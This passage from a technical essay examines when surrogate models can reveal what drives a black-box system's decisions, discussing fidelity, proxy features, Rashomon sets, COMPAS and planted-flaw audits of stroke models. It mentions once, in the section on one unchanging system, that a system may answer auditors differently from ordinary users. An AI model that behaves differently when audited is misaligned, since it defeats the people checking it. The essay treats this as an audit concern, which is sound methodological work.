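An auditor who finds that a surrogate relies heavily on income usually wants to conclude that income drives the black box's decisions. This doesn't follow by logic alone because, as *BELLA* (2023) points out, a black box could have produced any single output at random, whatever the case's features were. When many similar cases get similar outputs, one can reasonably infer that the features contributed. This abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, can go wrong when another explanation fits the outputs just as well.

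The inference depends on five assumptions:

1. The surrogate has high fidelity on the cases that matter to the audit.
2. The surrogate's data contain the inputs that the system uses.
3. Those inputs vary separately enough for the surrogate to tell them apart.
4. One unchanging system produced all the outputs.
5. The importance measure fits the question that the auditor is asking.

A good fidelity score does not establish all of these conditions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates two meanings of a "faithful" explanation. The explanation may approximate the model's outputs, or it may identify the features that matter and leave out the rest. An auditor who publishes a list of important features is claiming the second kind of faithfulness, but fidelity scores measure the first.

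### High fidelity on the cases that matter

Suppose a bank approves applicants with an income above 30, except those from one district, and refuses everyone else. Half of all applicants earn more than 30, 4% live in the district, and incomes there have the same distribution as elsewhere. The district rule changes the outcome only for the district's high earners, who are 2% of applicants. A surrogate that uses only income matches 98% of the bank's decisions and gives the district an importance of zero.

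A forest with plenty of data would probably find the rule if the auditor had recorded the district. But with 500 cases, only about 20 applicants would come from the district, and trees that must keep at least 25 cases in every final group could not isolate them. Calculating agreement separately for each class would not reveal the problem, because the income-only surrogate matches all of the bank's approvals and 96% of its refusals. The auditor would have to measure fidelity within the district, where it is only 50%. *DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a tool for building surrogates from one-split trees, warns that overall accuracy can also be a poor measure of fidelity when some mistakes are more serious than others.

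*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how surrogate fidelity varies between groups in real data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. It covered two types of black box and four explanation methods. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Rebalancing the surrogates' training data reduced the gaps but did not remove them. The surrogates were simple models, so tree ensembles might do better.

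They also proved that such gaps can hide discrimination. The disparity in approval rates between two groups differs between the surrogate and the black box by the difference in the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. The bank approves 50% of applicants from outside the district and none from inside it. The income-only surrogate approves 50% of both, so an auditor who studied only the surrogate would find no disparity.

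An overall fidelity score is a weighted average of the scores in different regions of the data. If the regions are A₁ to A_K, and D is the average squared disagreement between the surrogate and the system, then

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(A_k)\,D_k$$

where Pr(A_k) is the share of test cases in region k and D_k is the disagreement there. The score therefore mostly reflects the regions with the most test cases, which may not be the ones an auditor cares about.

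Christopher Burger measured this effect in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. He trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 locations close to its decision boundary. For each location he fitted a local surrogate, which covers only the area around a single case, to the network's outputs on 3,000 random points nearby. He then tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.109 immediately around the chosen locations but 0.054 overall. Only 4% of the test points fell that close, while 78% fell in the outermost region, where the surrogates did best. Burger's surrogates were simple logistic regressions, but the formula holds for any surrogate. In a loan audit, his 50 locations would correspond to applicants close to the bank's threshold, for whom a small difference changes the outcome.

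Fidelity can also fall when only the applicants change. If the bank opened a branch in the district and the district's share of applicants rose from 4% to 24%, the income-only surrogate's fidelity would fall from 98% to 88%. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves more generally that when an explanation performs about as well as the true model on average but is systematically wrong in one region, a modest shift of cases toward that region is enough to expose the error.

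High fidelity does not show that the system's behavior makes sense. In the California housing experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network only on middle-income areas, then tested it on both those areas and the richest tenth. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about the same in both. The network predicted real house prices better than the surrogate did in the middle-income areas, but worse in the richest areas. An auditor could not have detected this reversal from the fidelity score, which matters if the auditor also claims that the important features are good predictors of prices.

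A low importance score is evidence against a feature only if the surrogate copies the system well. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a network learned the wave-shaped function x·sin(x), and a linear surrogate fitted to the network had an R² of about −0.01. The best straight line through this wave is nearly flat, so it gives x almost no weight, although x is the network's only input. A tree ensemble could follow this wave easily, but it can miss other patterns.

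### Omitted inputs and proxies

Suppose that a system takes in one number, x₁, and returns it unchanged. The auditor does not have x₁ but has recorded x₂, which has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best possible surrogate predicts the average x₁ for each value of x₂:

$$g(x_2)=0.95\,x_2,\qquad R^2=1-\text{Var}(x_1-0.95\,x_2)=1-0.0975\approx 0.90$$

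This surrogate is more than "somewhat reliable" by the standard of H2O.ai's tutorial. Every importance measure assigns all the importance to x₂, the surrogate's only feature. But the system never reads x₂, so changing it while holding x₁ fixed would not change the output.

Collecting more features can make this worse. Suppose the auditor finds k proxies, each of which equals x₁ plus its own independent error, rescaled so that its correlation with x₁ is again 0.95. The best surrogate then has

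$$R^2=\frac{0.95^2\,k}{1+0.95^2\,(k-1)}$$

which is 0.95 for two proxies and 0.99 for ten. The surrogate would copy the system almost perfectly without containing a single input that the system uses. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that the data are complete.

Low fidelity is more informative than high fidelity. If a system always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the auditor has all of those inputs, a flexible surrogate should approach perfect fidelity as the number of cases grows. When fidelity levels off well below that, the system probably either uses an input the auditor has not recorded or involves some randomness. Outsiders who study commercial rankings, such as Amazon's, should expect to be missing some inputs because companies do not publish everything their systems use.

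The auditor also needs the values that the system received. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and court staff sometimes enter them incorrectly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calculates that if staff mistyped 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one error. An auditor who took the correct values from court files would be trying to explain scores that the system calculated from different numbers.

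A surrogate can assign importance to a feature the system never uses if that feature is correlated with ones it does use. Rudin notes that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, though race is correlated with both in all the datasets she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore predict such a model's outputs fairly accurately from race, and its importance scores would make the model appear to discriminate by race even though race is not one of its inputs.

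A surrogate can also hide a feature that the system uses, if other features contain enough information to reconstruct it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about which features a black box uses. They also derived a limit on how much fidelity is lost by leaving a feature out. Suppose that a system uses race, that the best explanation disagrees with it in 2% of cases, and that the best model without race disagrees with it in 1%. Suppose also that this second model is just as easy to explain without race as with it. Then there is an explanation that never mentions race and disagrees with the system in at most 2 + 2 × 1 = 4% of cases, so a reader who accepts 95% fidelity would accept it.

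### Equally good surrogates

Recording x₁ as well as x₂ does not always solve the problem. A surrogate that uses only x₁ fits perfectly, but one that uses the average of x₁ and x₂ still has an R² of 0.975, which would rise to 0.995 if the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.95. A tree ensemble would learn to rely more on x₁ given enough exact scores, but it might not be able to distinguish the two features from a few hundred approvals and refusals. If x₂ were an exact duplicate of x₁, it could not distinguish them with any amount of data.

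Several models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how two models in the set can give different explanations for the same prediction. A surrogate is one member of such a set, and the training algorithm's random choices may determine which one the auditor gets.

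Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting a range of importance instead of a single score. They start with a form of permutation importance called model reliance, which is the model's error after shuffling a feature divided by its error before. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. They then find the lowest and highest values among all the models in the Rashomon set R:

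$$\text{range}_j=\left[\min_{g\in R}\text{MR}_j(g),\;\max_{g\in R}\text{MR}_j(g)\right]$$

where MR_j(g) is model g's reliance on feature j. If even the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature. A wide range means that the data cannot settle how important it is, which often happens when features overlap.

They applied the method to the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used a flexible class of models that were not tree ensembles and set the tolerance at about 10% above the error that such models typically reached. The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony. The ranges do not overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on the second group. The values from a single model, 1.09 and 2.78, would have suggested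 the same ranking but would not have shown how much another good model's values might differ.

To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through features missing from the data. Nobody can check this without seeing COMPAS. In simulations with linear models, their intervals usually contained the correct value when the true relationship was moderately curved, but not when it was strongly curved. More data generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

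The exact range is hard to calculate for complicated classes of models. An auditor who uses tree ensembles can approximate it by training many of them with different settings, keeping those with nearly the best fidelity, and reporting the lowest and highest importance for each feature. The resulting range will probably be too narrow, since it includes only models that the training algorithm finds. It is still more informative than averaging the models, as Caraker and his colleagues did to get stable rankings, because an average hides how much the models disagree.

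#### How much do equally good models disagree?

In Li's simulation, a credit score was a simple sum of four independent features, and five types of model learned to predict it with low error. All five ranked the number of credit inquiries first and the length of the credit history second. Two of them swapped the last two features, whose true importances were almost equal, at 25 and 24. The random forest got the whole order right. Li presents the differences as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted, but the results also suggest that the ranking of two independent features is fairly reliable when their importances are far apart.

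The third experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* used census data, in which features do overlap. Burger fitted local surrogates to a random forest's predictions for 250 people and varied only how he generated the nearby cases used to train them. When he shuffled some or all of the features among those cases, the top-ranked feature changed for 16% to 20% of people, while fidelity hardly changed. Even drawing a fresh sample the same way changed the top feature for 8%. His surrogates were linear and each explained the prediction for one person, so the percentages may be quite different for a tree ensemble trained on a whole dataset.

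In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared models from two automated toolkits, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they kept the models that performed almost as well as the best one, identified the feature that most often ranked near the top, and calculated the share of models in which even this feature did not rank highly. With AutoGluon, the share was close to zero for most datasets when the tolerance for lower performance was small. With H2O, it was markedly higher and varied more.

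Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Woźnica and colleagues limited H2O to 20 models per run and calculated importance differently for its neural networks. A share of zero is also a weak guarantee, since it requires the models to agree on only one feature. These models predicted real outcomes, whereas surrogates predict another model's outputs, which are less noisy, so surrogates might disagree less. Woźnica and colleagues also warn of "x-hacking", choosing among equally good models according to the explanation they give. An auditor could do this with surrogates, and so could a company that wanted its system to look fair. Training several surrogates and publishing all their results makes x-hacking harder.

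### One unchanging system

Large language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives its less common answer 10% of the time, whatever the question. A surrogate does best by always predicting the more common answer, because nothing in the question indicates when the model will give the other one. Its expected agreement with the model is therefore at most 90%.

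If a language model chooses between two answers and gives its usual one 90% of the time, even a surrogate that has learned everything there is to learn will match it only 90% of the time. An auditor might mistake this for a flaw in the surrogate. If the auditor asked the model each question twice, the two answers would match even less often, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Repeating some of the questions helps the auditor estimate the highest fidelity a surrogate could reach. The auditor can also ask each question five times and use the majority answer, which will be the usual one about 99% of the time. Someone who has only decision records normally sees each case once and can do neither.

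The inference can also fail if the system changed during the period the records cover. Suppose a lender approved everyone with a high income until June and has since approved everyone with low debt. Half of the records come from each period, half of the applicants meet each condition, and income and debt are independent. A surrogate trained without dates will approve people who meet both conditions and refuse people who meet neither. It will match all of the lender's decisions about these people but only half of its decisions about everyone else, so its fidelity will be 75%. It will also give income and debt equal importance, which is wrong for both periods.

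An auditor could detect the change by training a surrogate on the older records and testing it on the newer ones, where fidelity would fall from 100% to 50%. Holding out a random quarter of the records would not reveal the change, because the held-out cases would contain the same mixture. Including the date as a feature would also work, since the surrogate would use it to separate the two rules. If a company runs two versions at the same time, though, dates will not separate them, and the auditor will need a record of which version made each decision.

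A system may also answer auditors differently from ordinary users, in which case the surrogate describes only the answers that auditors get.

### A measure that fits the question

An auditor can read too much into a surrogate's importance scores even when its fidelity is high. In the example with the omitted input, x₂ drives the outputs only in the sense that it predicts them. Li separates claims about a fitted model, the data in hand, the wider population and causes, and notes that each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

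The choice of method can change the answer considerably. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP also counted the patient's body mass index against the prediction, while two of the other methods counted it in favor. The methods differ partly because they make different artificial changes to the patient's data to test how the network responds.

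Rawal and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well their top features predict the model's outputs on real cases. This avoids artificial data but cannot detect a proxy when the real input is missing, so x₂ would rate highly even though the system never reads it.

Permutation importance, like the mean absolute SHAP value, can rank a feature low when it determines the outcome for only a few people. Suppose that a surrogate has learned the bank's district rule perfectly and that only 4% of applicants live in the district. Shuffling income lowers the surrogate's accuracy by 48 percentage points, but shuffling the district lowers it by only 3.8, even though the district is the only reason that high earners who live there are refused. The drop is small partly because most applicants' district value stays the same after the shuffle.

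Fisher and colleagues derived a formula that relates permutation importance to the effect of changing a feature. It applies to a yes-or-no feature and a model that gives the true average outcome for every combination of features. Importance increases with the size of the effect and with how evenly the feature's two values are spread, so a feature that is the same for everyone has no importance, however large its effect would be. The formula holds only if no unrecorded factor influences both the feature and the outcome, and if both values of the feature occur with every combination of the other features. In an audit, omitted inputs can violate the first condition, and features that always move together violate the second.

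The direction of a feature's estimated effect also depends on the choice of cases. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple surrogates to a neural network's outputs within circles of different sizes around one point. A higher value of the first feature made one class more likely in the largest circle but less likely in the smaller ones. A tree ensemble can represent both patterns, but a summary such as the average slope of its partial dependence plot would still depend on which cases the auditor included. A claim about refused applicants close to the threshold should therefore be based on those applicants, not on everyone in the records.

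### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues against using surrogates to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that computed exactly what the original model computes would be the same model, leaving no need for the original, and any other surrogate must misrepresent the original somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and people relying on the explanation can't be sure whether they are looking at one of those cases. Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly may use completely different features. Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, and suggests a possible ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an understandable model performs equally well.

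The usual reply is that outsiders often have no other access. Rudin's advice is useful to people who build, buy or regulate systems, but a journalist or a refused applicant cannot replace the bank's model. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are only secret, and she thinks COMPAS is the second kind. An exact copy of a secret model would be extremely valuable to an outsider, who does not have the original. Following this reasoning, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici note that proprietary models "cannot be studied directly" and study COMPAS through its published scores instead.

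This reply justifies trying the method, but it does not make the results more reliable, because a surrogate can rely on a proxy whether or not better evidence is available. A surrogate's errors also matter less for some claims than for others. If it mispredicts the bank's decision for 10% of applicants and the errors are spread evenly, it can still support the claim that income matters much more than debt to the bank's decisions overall. However, it would be a poor basis for telling one applicant why the bank refused her.

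Rudin also proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. A trend can still be important. For example, an auditor might find that a bank refuses high earners from one district far more often than high earners elsewhere. That disparity exists whether or not the bank's system receives an address.

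## Tests on models the researchers hold

Researchers who hold the black box can check what a surrogate's importance scores suggest about it. They can edit an input and run the model again, build a known flaw into the model and see whether an auditor finds it, or calculate the black box's own importance scores and compare them with the surrogate's. Hemenway and Wolfe built all six essay-scoring networks in their study but describe none of these checks, so their most striking result remains open to several explanations.

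### What the essay scorers respond to

The essays answered three writing prompts for students in grades 6 and 8. The networks agreed well with human graders. Their weighted kappa was roughly 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For each network, Hemenway and Wolfe trained a forest of 100 trees, each at most ten splits deep, on 80% of the essays and measured its fidelity on the other 20%. They also tried three simpler methods that combine the 61 features into a few summary scores, then fit a linear regression to the network's output.

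| Method | R² across the six networks | Essays used to calculate R² |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of features chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest on the separate features | 0.81–0.95 | Held out |

The forest had the highest R² for every network even though its test was harder. However, none of the simpler methods was a linear regression on the 61 separate features, so the comparison cannot show that trees were necessary. The forest may have done better because it could capture thresholds and interactions, or only because the summary scores lost information.

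The most important feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighboring sentences with the number of sentences in the essay. "Response completeness", which depends only on the number of sentences and reaches its maximum at five, also ranked high for every network. The forests may therefore partly reflect how the networks' scores vary with essay length. The rankings used mean absolute SHAP values, so they do not show whether longer essays scored higher.

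Expression and Conventions shared 17 of their 20 most important features for the first prompt, 15 for the second and 18 for the third. Two random sets of 20 features out of 61 would share six or seven. Students who organize an essay well often write correct sentences too, so this overlap is not necessarily a fault in the networks.

Hemenway and Wolfe then compared the important features with the rubrics that describe what graders should look for. One researcher listed in advance which features represent each part of each rubric. For each forest, they took the 15 most important features and calculated what share of their combined importance came from listed features. That share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions, where the list covered grammar and mechanics, consistent usage and control of complex sentences.

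The low figure could describe the networks accurately. A network trained to predict Conventions scores might respond mostly to length and cohesion, because students who write long, cohesive essays also tend to make fewer mistakes. That would be a serious fault, because a student who wrote a short essay in flawless English could get a low score for grammar.

Crude features could produce the same figure. The count of grammar problems covers only certain errors in subject-verb agreement, and the count of punctuation problems covers simple patterns such as repeated full stops and missing spaces. "Word-form consistency" is the share of words that appear in their dictionary form, so every correct plural or past tense lowers it. If the networks respond to mistakes that no feature records, a forest can only use features that correlate with those mistakes, and cohesion may be one of them. Grammar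 may also account for some of the 5% to 19% of the variation that the forests failed to reproduce. Several of the grammar features also combine the same few counts. SHAP divides credit among overlapping features, so each of them could fall outside the top 15 even if they mattered a lot together.

The figure also depends heavily on one researcher's list, which was not independently validated. Cohesion strength is the leading feature in both cases, but it counts as a match only for Expression, whose rubric covers organization. The Conventions list has no such category, so the feature lowers that figure while raising the one for Expression. The high figure for Expression is not independent evidence that those networks follow the rubric, because Hemenway and Wolfe designed several of the composite features with the rubrics in mind.

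The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations. Altering essays and scoring them again might have done so, but they describe no such test. For example, they could have added grammatical mistakes to a few hundred essays, kept the number of sentences the same, and run the Conventions networks again. A sharp fall in the scores would have shown that the networks do respond to grammar and that the problem lay in the features or the list. The lack of such a test also limits the finding about cohesion. Cohesion strength is the researchers' own measure and not an input to the networks, so its rank shows only that it helps to predict a score, not that making an essay more cohesive would raise it.

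### Auditing models with planted flaws

Liu and Yang's stroke models allow a stricter test, because the researchers knew what the auditor should find. Their auditor, GPT-6 Astra, had a full list of the models' 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms, so omitted inputs could not skew its findings. For each of two outcomes, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a set of gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and some terms for pairs of inputs. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models.

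The researchers planted the flaws in the models' log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds divides the odds by about 2.7. For example, in one copy of the neural network that predicts death within six months, they subtracted 1 for women with hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision. This lowers a prediction that should be 21.5%, the death rate in the test data, to 9%. In another copy, they reversed the effect of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors know is a risk factor. In the third, they added 1 for every patient with a systolic blood pressure above 159, a cut-off that a program had picked at random.

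The auditor examined each of the 32 models three times. In each run, it could write code to query the model and returned a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The surrogates were sums of straight lines, bends and products of two inputs. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in each of an analyst's simpler surrogates.

| Type of model audited | Average R², auditor's surrogates | Average R², analyst's surrogates | Problems reported per run |
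|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |

Fidelity was lowest for the neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree-based models to be the hardest to copy. Surrogate forests might show a different pattern. A forest's output changes only in steps, so it may copy boosted trees more easily than the smooth curves of a logistic regression.

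The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on one model, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. Runs on the same model always agreed, so the auditor in effect found 23 of 24 flaws. Logistic regression was also the type of model the auditor copied most accurately, so high fidelity did not guarantee that it would report the flaw. The surrogate for the missed model may have contained the reversed effect without the auditor recognizing it as a mistake.

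An ordinary program did slightly better than the language model, finding all 24 flaws. It searches for subgroups with unusual predictions, risk factors with the wrong direction, and sudden steps. Liu and Yang point out that the comparison is uneven, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote the program and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But its instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

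#### What carries over to tree ensembles

A forest trained on the flawed models' outputs could learn all three kinds of flaw, but its importance scores would not necessarily reveal them. Reversing a risk factor leaves the size of its effect the same, so its importance would hardly change. An auditor who read only the ranking would probably miss these flaws, which make up 8 of the 24. A subgroup flaw might make sex and hemianopia somewhat more important, but the scores would not show that the model underestimates the risk for women with hemianopia. To find such flaws, an auditor would need partial dependence plots, signed SHAP values or a search through subgroups. The 69 successful runs are therefore good evidence for auditing through queries but much weaker evidence for ranking features.

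A forest's partial dependence plots could also produce false alarms. The auditor reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang checked the 1,089 that they could test on the models. A reported step or subgroup passed only if it changed the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal passed if the risk factor lowered the model's predicted risk on average. They expected about 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did.

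The researchers then looked into why reports failed and found that 412 described something that was in the model but too small to pass. Almost all of these were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions naturally move in steps. The median size was 0.15, which raises the odds by about 16%. Another 79 reports were correct for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the reports checked, matched nothing the researchers could find. The researchers chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for the first one, so many of the 412 may describe effects that are real but too small to matter.

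Without an answer key, it is hard to tell the serious problems from the rest. The planted flaw was first on the auditor's list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But the auditor also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only 6 of them, so ranking first doesn't show that a problem is a serious flaw. A surrogate forest adds a further difficulty because its predictions change in steps even when the black box's predictions change smoothly. An auditor who sees a jump in the forest's predictions should query the black box on both sides of the cut-off before reporting it.

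#### A faithful description can repeat the model's mistakes

Liu and Yang also tested whether the relationships the auditor inferred from the clean models were true of patients. They trained the models on patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 and tested the relationships on those who entered later. The auditor listed 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 68 of them (11%) held in the later patients, where the test was whether a regression found an effect in the stated direction with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Random pairs of inputs with random directions passed the same test 6% of the time.

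A conventional regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of 101 relationships, and 28% of them held. When the researchers first removed relationships that were not statistically clear in the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for the language model and 30% for the scan. The test could detect strong effects, since all 17 of the scan's relationships that were on the established list passed.

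The surrogates described the models well, and the rate was low because the models had learned some patterns that were probably noise. These patterns would mislead a researcher looking for new risk factors, but even if they are not medically real, a hospital needs to know about them to understand why its model gives a patient a high score.

### Internal fidelity

The most direct way to check a surrogate's importance scores is to calculate the black box's own scores for the same cases. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, use the term internal fidelity for the similarity between the two sets. Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, proposed combining surrogates with Shapley values and introduced a measure called Top j Similarity to compare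 two explanations. The review *Unifying VXAI* describes it as the average overlap between the two models' most important features:

$$\text{Top-}j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|T_j(f,x_i)\cap T_j(g,x_i)\right|}{j}$$

where T_j(f, x_i) is the set of the j most important features in the black box's output for case i, and T_j(g, x_i) is the same for the surrogate. The overlap expected by chance is j divided by the total number of features. An overlap of 50% would be impressive for the top 3 of 61 features, but unremarkable for the top 30.

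Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, compare the SHAP values themselves. Their measure, ShapGAP, is the average distance between the two models' values:

$$\text{ShapGAP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\left(\phi^{f}(x_i),\phi^{g}(x_i)\right)$$

Here φ^f(x_i) and φ^g(x_i) are the lists of SHAP values for case i. The distance d can be the straight-line distance, which increases when one model gives a feature more weight than the other does, or the cosine distance, which compares only the relative sizes and signs of the values.

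The earlier lender example, in which C is an exact copy of income (A), shows how these measures can differ from output fidelity. If half of the surrogate forest's trees use A and half use C, the forest reproduces every decision, so its fidelity is 100%. For an applicant with a high income and no default (B), the SHAP values are:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's system | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
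| Surrogate forest | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The straight-line distance between the two rows is 0.27 and the cosine distance is 0.13. Both would be 0 if the explanations matched.

#### Does high output fidelity bring matching importances?

Mariotti and colleagues found that choosing the surrogate with the highest fidelity can mean choosing the one with less faithful explanations. They trained logistic regressions and small decision trees to copy black boxes on two standard datasets, one on breast cancer and one on credit risk. The logistic regressions had higher fidelity, agreeing with the black box's classes more often than the trees did, but their ShapGAP was much larger, which means their explanations were less faithful.

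Two features of the experiment may have widened this difference. The black box for the credit data was a random forest, which a decision tree probably resembles more closely than a logistic regression does. The fidelity measure also counted only agreement on classes, while SHAP values explain scores. Two models can classify every applicant the same way and still give them quite different probabilities. So the result is a good reason to measure fidelity on scores where they are available, but it does not show that a tree-ensemble surrogate with a high R² will have the wrong importances.

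The mathematics of SHAP values explains when the importances have to match. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, make use of the fact that SHAP values are additive. If a black box f is the sum of a surrogate g and the remaining error f − g, then for every feature

$$\phi_j(f)=\phi_j(g)+\phi_j(f-g)$$

The error in a surrogate's SHAP value is the SHAP value of the difference between the surrogate's output and the original model's. A feature's SHAP value is a weighted average of the changes in output when that feature becomes known. If the surrogate's output is within ε of the original model's on every case used in this calculation, each change is wrong by at most 2ε, and so is the SHAP value.

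However, the interventional calculation also uses artificial cases. In the lender example, it creates cases with a high A and a low C, a combination no real applicant has. If such a case has no default, the lender's system approves it, but half of the forest's trees do not, so the forest's score is 0.5. The forest matches the system perfectly on real applicants, but its large errors on these artificial cases make its SHAP values wrong. High fidelity leads to matching SHAP values only if it extends to the artificial cases, and an ordinary held-out test does not measure fidelity on those cases.

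#### Evidence from other kinds of model

Some studies have found a closer match than Mariotti and colleagues did. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) used LightGBM, the gradient-boosting program in Microsoft's dashboard, to copy a forecasting system that combines several models. The researchers injected an artificial price feature whose true effect they knew, and the surrogate's SHAP values for it had a correlation of 0.961 with that effect. Correlation ignores scale, so the SHAP values could still have misstated the size of the effect. The test also covered only that one feature, and the researchers advise caution about extending the result to the original features, which may overlap in ways that an injected feature does not.

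*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared several surrogates of a simulator with one another. Surrogates that made similar predictions also tended to have similar SHAP values, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two kinds of similarity. The paper argues that several types of surrogate are very unlikely to share the same accidental pattern. Agreement between them therefore suggests that a pattern is not an accident of training, but surrogates trained on the same data can still share a mistake that comes from the data, such as relying on the same proxy. Only a comparison with the simulator's own SHAP values would reveal such a mistake, and calculating those can take too much computation.

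In Chlenski and colleagues' tests on language models, the results depended on which questions were compared and how much text was deleted. The gap between agreement on outputs and agreement on the effects of deleting a sentence shrank or vanished when the researchers separated the questions by correct answer. For questions whose correct answer was yes, the median R² was 0.50 for outputs and 0.43 for the effects of deletions. For questions whose correct answer was no, the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.17.

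They also examined when one model could identify the sentence that most influenced another. Qwen 2.5-14B, a model with public weights, identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, and 47% of the time in the rest. Random guessing would have been right 29% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when its explanation would also apply to GPT-4o. A tree ensemble's top feature may likewise be more trustworthy when it is much more important than the other features.

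#### Correcting a surrogate's SHAP values

A researcher who can calculate SHAP values for the black box may not seem to need a surrogate at all. The difficulty is the cost of calculating them for models other than trees. Researchers have therefore begun to use tree ensembles to estimate the black box's own SHAP values. The method of Thies and colleagues, ProxySHAP, works on one prediction at a time:

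1. Choose a sample of subsets of the features.
2. For each subset, hide the other features and record the black box's output.
3. Train boosted trees to predict these outputs from which features were visible.
4. Calculate the trees' exact SHAP values.
5. Where it helps, use the same sample to estimate the SHAP values of the remaining error, and add them.

These trees learn from the artificial cases that SHAP values depend on, so they avoid the problem in the lender example. The last step corrects their remaining errors. Thies and colleagues note that without this step, the result can stay biased no matter how many subsets the researcher tries, because the trees may never match the black box exactly.

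In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP measured interactions between features with lower error than the best earlier methods. The correction reliably improved the scores of single features, but it could make interaction estimates worse because its random error grows quickly with the number of features involved. The researchers recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) had tested the same kind of correction for single features. It trained XGBoost on 90% of the sampled subsets at a time, so the correction could use subsets the trees had not seen. With large samples, the error was often several orders of magnitude smaller than with other methods. For the datasets with 30 or more features, though, the black boxes were themselves forests, chosen because their exact values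 are known. Trees copy other trees well, so the advantage may be smaller for neural networks.

The method still takes many queries. Thies and colleagues used 2,048 to explain one output of a model that matches images with text. An auditor could use the method on a small sample of cases, compare the results with those of an ordinary surrogate forest, and use the forest for the rest if the two agree.

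## Experiments that choose the system's inputs

An auditor with query access can invent cases in which each feature varies independently of the others. A feature's importance then reflects its effect on the output rather than its correlation with the output.

### Varying each feature independently

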